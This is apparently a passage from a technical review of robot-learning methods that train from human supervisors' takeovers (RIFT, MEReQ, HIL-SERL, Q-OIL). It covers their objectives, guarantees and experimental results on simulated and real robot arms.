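RIFT guarantees that the new policy's takeover rate is no higher than the prior's, and strictly lower unless the prior's rate was already the lowest possible. This is because the new policy minimizes the takeover rate plus a penalty for distance from the prior, so its total can't exceed the prior's. The prior has the smallest penalty of any policy, so the new policy's takeover rate can't exceed the prior's either. RLIF lacks this guarantee because its bonus for random actions can raise the takeover rate if the bonus is too large.

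The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it covers only takeovers. A second result covers the task, but it is weak. If $\log \pi_0$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward wherever an intervention-free policy can go, RIFT loses at most $2\epsilon + \log|\mathcal{A}|$ of average reward per step, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With three actions, the last term alone is 1.1, so in the corridor, where driving earns 1 and standing still earns 0, a robot that never moves would satisfy the bound.

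### When the prior helps

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on a simulated lunar lander, a running robot and a two-legged walker. The prior policies were cloned from an expert and varied in skill. RIFT beat RLIF most clearly when the prior was good and the interventions gave little information about the task.

RIFT also coped well with supervisor errors. With the lander, it succeeded 95% of the time even when the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for an intervention. Unnecessary interventions were harder to handle:

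| Chance of an unnecessary intervention per run | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 95% |
| 90% | 67% | 91% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

Each intervention ended the run, so at the highest rate the robot rarely saw what happened later in a landing.

Some lander policies did things that neither the expert nor the prior had done. When the rule also stopped the lander at descent speeds the expert used, RIFT learned to approach very slowly, and sometimes to circle back for a second attempt. Some RIFT landers crashed into the ground when the rule depended only on horizontal movement and so did nothing to discourage crashing.

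Pronovost and colleagues also tested a prior that shouldn't help, a policy trained from scratch to avoid interventions. It succeeded in nearly half its runs, and RIFT hardly changed that rate, because the prior contained no information beyond the interventions. A completely random prior is even less useful, since it makes RIFT's objective the same as RLIF's.

The prior's original action probabilities made training unstable, so Pronovost and colleagues replaced them with a narrow bell curve around the prior's usual action. Keeping the policy close to the prior then amounts to penalizing the squared distance between the policy's action and that usual action, with the same strength in every state. This loses some information, since a prior might concentrate its probability on one steering angle in a doorway but spread it over many in an open hall.

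The lander also trained for 2.5 million steps. At the corridor robot's five steps per second, that would take about 139 hours, compared with seven minutes for PVP4Real. A real robot could reuse old data and might need far fewer steps, but RIFT was tested only in simulation.

### MEReQ: inferring only what the prior gets wrong

RIFT leaves the person's reward unknown. In MEReQ, Chen and colleagues try to infer it, but only the part that differs from the prior's. They write the person's reward as

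$$r_h(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \theta \cdot f(s,a),$$

where $f$ is a list of measurable features, such as the height of a tool above a table, and $\theta$ gives their weights. The algorithm never needs to know $r_0$. It does need someone to list the features on which the person and the prior might disagree.

Each round begins with supervised runs. The algorithm then compares the features during takeovers with those of the robot's current policy in a simulator, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference:

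$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\bar f_{\text{takeovers}} - \bar f_{\text{robot}}\big).$$

Residual Q-learning updates the policy with the new weights, and these two steps repeat until the difference is small. Then the person supervises the robot again. Training ends when the person is in control for less than a set share of the time.

In the bottle-pushing task, the height feature is 0 at the table and 1 at 10 cm or more. If the tool averages 2 cm during takeovers and 6 cm when the robot acts alone, the feature difference is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. A step size $\eta$ of 0.2 moves the height weight from 0 to $-0.08$, which begins to favor pushing lower. In the simulated version, the expert's true weight was $-0.8$.

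In the corridor, this comparison could lead MEReQ to infer that the person likes being close to walls. Takeovers happen near the wall, so the robot's average clearance might be 0.5 m during them and 0.9 m over whole runs. Chen and colleagues' full method reduces this risk by also counting the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as the person's own behavior, much as EIL treats those steps as good enough. In simulated bottle pushing, this cut the number of expert-controlled steps needed from 3,338 to 1,707, but it made little difference in the other three simulated tasks.

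### How much human control MEReQ saves

All seven of Chen and colleagues' tasks concern how something is done. For example, the person wants a car kept in the right lane, a bottle pushed near its base, or a pillow grasped at its center. Three of the tasks had a human supervisor. The table extends the earlier count of human-controlled steps in the bottle task to the other two human-supervised tasks and to the cloning methods, using the same 5% threshold.

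| Method | Highway (simulated car) | Bottle (real arm) | Pillow (real arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 654 | 423 | 149 |
| HG-DAgger | 864 | 450 | 456 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 927 | 524 | 497 |
| Inferring the whole reward, starting from the prior | 1,270 | 564 | 234 |
| Inferring the whole reward, starting from scratch | 2,482 | 879 | 376 |

MEReQ needed the least human control in all three tasks. In the bottle task, its lead over HG-DAgger was only 27 steps, far less than the margin of error of about 100 steps on each figure. The pillow task is better evidence, because the cloning methods needed about three times as much human control as MEReQ. Both cloning methods also started from a copy of the prior's behavior, so having a prior doesn't by itself explain MEReQ's advantage.

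MEReQ had the same advantage with simulated experts at the 5% threshold, although on the highway task the difference was tiny, with MEReQ needing 1,819 steps and HG-DAgger 1,871. At a looser threshold of 15%, intervention-weighted regression learned bottle pushing in fewer steps than MEReQ.

Chen and colleagues had written the expert's reward themselves, so they could also check what the simulated robots had learned. Policies that had each reached a takeover rate of 10% or less in bottle pushing still differed a lot in how well they satisfied the expert. The expert scored an average of $-116$ per run on its own reward, compared with $-141$ for MEReQ, $-158$ for HG-DAgger and $-228$ for intervention-weighted regression.

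One reason may be that the expert's reward penalized sharp acceleration, but the expert took over based only on the tool's height and the bottle's progress. Of all the methods, HG-DAgger's acceleration was least like the expert's, and MEReQ's was most like it. MEReQ's prior policy had already learned to move gently, so it didn't need takeovers to learn that.

Chen and colleagues trained the prior policies in their MEReQ experiments on hand-written rewards, so only the new preference didn't need one. MEReQ also needs a simulator, and one for the corridor would have to include pedestrians. Each task had one human supervisor. The highway supervisor was told to keep to the right lane, so that preference may not have been their own.

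### Using takeovers to reach a reward sooner

With a task reward, a robot can learn from its own successes and failures, and human takeovers mainly help it reach those successes. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, is a widely used base for this approach. As Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it, a robot arm learns from a success signal through off-policy reinforcement learning, and a person takes over when needed. The training data includes both the person's steps and the robot's, and the method makes few assumptions about why the person intervened or how well they acted.

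The success signal often comes from a classifier, a network trained to recognize success in camera images. In one of Teegavarapu and colleagues' tasks, the arm gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects a pen in a bowl and 0 at every other step. TD learning then passes that value back to the actions that led to the success, whether the person or the robot chose them.

This protects the robot from bad corrections, since a person's action gains value only if it leads to success. But even a good correction gains no value until a run that includes it succeeds, and few runs succeed early in training. When people supervised simulated arms, HIL-SERL's learning method failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on another. HG-DAgger, which ignores the reward, did better in the same number of steps.

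### Q-OIL's bonus and its two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives human-controlled steps a small bonus $b$ to make the robot explore what the person did. They had found that people's corrections are often poor, so they wanted the bonus to guide the robot without forcing it to copy them.

Adding the bonus to the reward would cause trouble, because TD learning would pass it back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics, meaning two networks that estimate Q-values. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, with the target

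$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_n}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The optimistic critic adds the bonus at the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,I + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_n}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The task critic never receives a bonus, so it has none to pass back. The policy then maximizes the optimistic critic's values, with a light cloning term on the human's actions:

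$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_n}\big[Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{I=1}\big[\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)\big], \qquad \lambda \approx 0.1.$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two designs would assign the following values to the six steps beside the corridor wall. This assumes that no run has succeeded yet and that the policy has learned to choose the person's actions at steps 3 and 4.

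| Step | Executed action | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | toward the wall (robot) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | toward the wall (robot) | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | toward the wall (robot) | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | away from the wall (human) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 4 | away from the wall (human) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | along the corridor (robot) | 0 | 0 |

With one critic, drifting toward the wall gains value because it leads to a takeover, much as it does with PVP's labels. Using two critics removes this gain but doesn't penalize the drift, so the robot has to learn from the task reward that drifting wastes time.

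Teegavarapu and colleagues saw the same problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck before reaching its goal. In simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The bonus is also meant to fade by itself. As the robot improves, takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the training data, so the optimistic critic approaches the task critic. In a short session the bonus may fade only a little, because the early takeovers stay in the data.

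### Results on real arms

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a real arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Training started with 10 to 20 demonstrations and lasted up to 10,000 steps per task. They report success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all three tasks.

Two harder tests, on a two-armed robot, combined a prior policy with a task reward. In bag assembly, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and insert the bottle. In coffee pouring, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour them into a beaker. The prior policy was a pretrained vision-language-action model, adapted to each task with 25 demonstrations and then left unchanged. Q-OIL trained a second, smaller network that adjusted the model's actions slightly,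 by up to 0.02 radians per joint.

| Task | Measure | Reinforcement learning with cloning | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly | Full task completed | 0% of 30 trials | 50% of 30 trials |
| Bag assembly | Steps under human control in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee pouring | Full task completed | 30% of 10 trials | 70% of 10 trials |
| Coffee pouring | Steps under human control in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

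The comparison method is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so these trials test the effect of the bonus. Both methods learned to do the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube, much better than the original model. They differed mainly in the second part.

The difference on the bag task is too large to be luck in the test trials. The difference on the coffee task is less certain, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. Each method also seems to have been trained only once per task, so some of the difference on either task could come from that training run or from how the supervisor behaved during it.

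### Whether to leave the reward-free setting

A task reward solves the problem of the robot standing still, because the robot gets the reward only if it arrives. It also lets the robot outperform its supervisor, which copying can't do reliably. And it makes the robot less dependent on one person's judgment, because the reward stays the same when the supervisor reacts late or gets tired.

One objection is that someone has to build a success detector for each new task. Recognizing a pen in a bowl requires different training images from recognizing an open shirt button. In the corridor, the supervisor could instead press a button when the robot reaches the far end, which would be little extra work for someone already watching. Following a person across a parking lot is harder to score this way because there is no moment at which the robot has succeeded.

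I find the objection about manner more serious, as a success signal says nothing about how the robot should do the task.

 

In coffee pouring, a trial counted as a success if at least half the beans ended up in the beaker, so a robot could spill the rest on the table and still receive full reward. A discounted reward can also work against the person's preference. If giving a pedestrian more room adds two seconds, or 10 steps, it lowers the value of arriving by about 10% with $\gamma = 0.99$. The supervisor's takeovers would counteract this, but Q-OIL's bonus fades as they become rarer. Teegavarapu and colleagues want it to fade so that human errors don't bias the final policy, but a preference for giving pedestrians more room would fade in the same way.

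A robot may also learn to trigger the detector without doing the task. If a classifier mistakes a pen held above the bowl for a pen inside it, the robot gets the reward by holding the pen there. A supervisor who notices can take over, but Q-OIL then adds a bonus for the person's actions without penalizing the robot's. Someone would also have to correct the classifier.

Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered its success rate, but perhaps only because the reward conflicted with PVP's fixed labels. Q-OIL keeps its bonus out of the task critic, and its results show that rewards and takeovers can work together.

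Teegavarapu and colleagues tested versions of Q-OIL without the bonus, the cloning term or the second critic, but not without the task reward, so their tests don't show how much the reward contributed. With no reward, the task critic would have nothing to learn, and Q-OIL would amount to cloning plus a small fixed value for human actions. PVP without TD learning was similar, and it did poorly.
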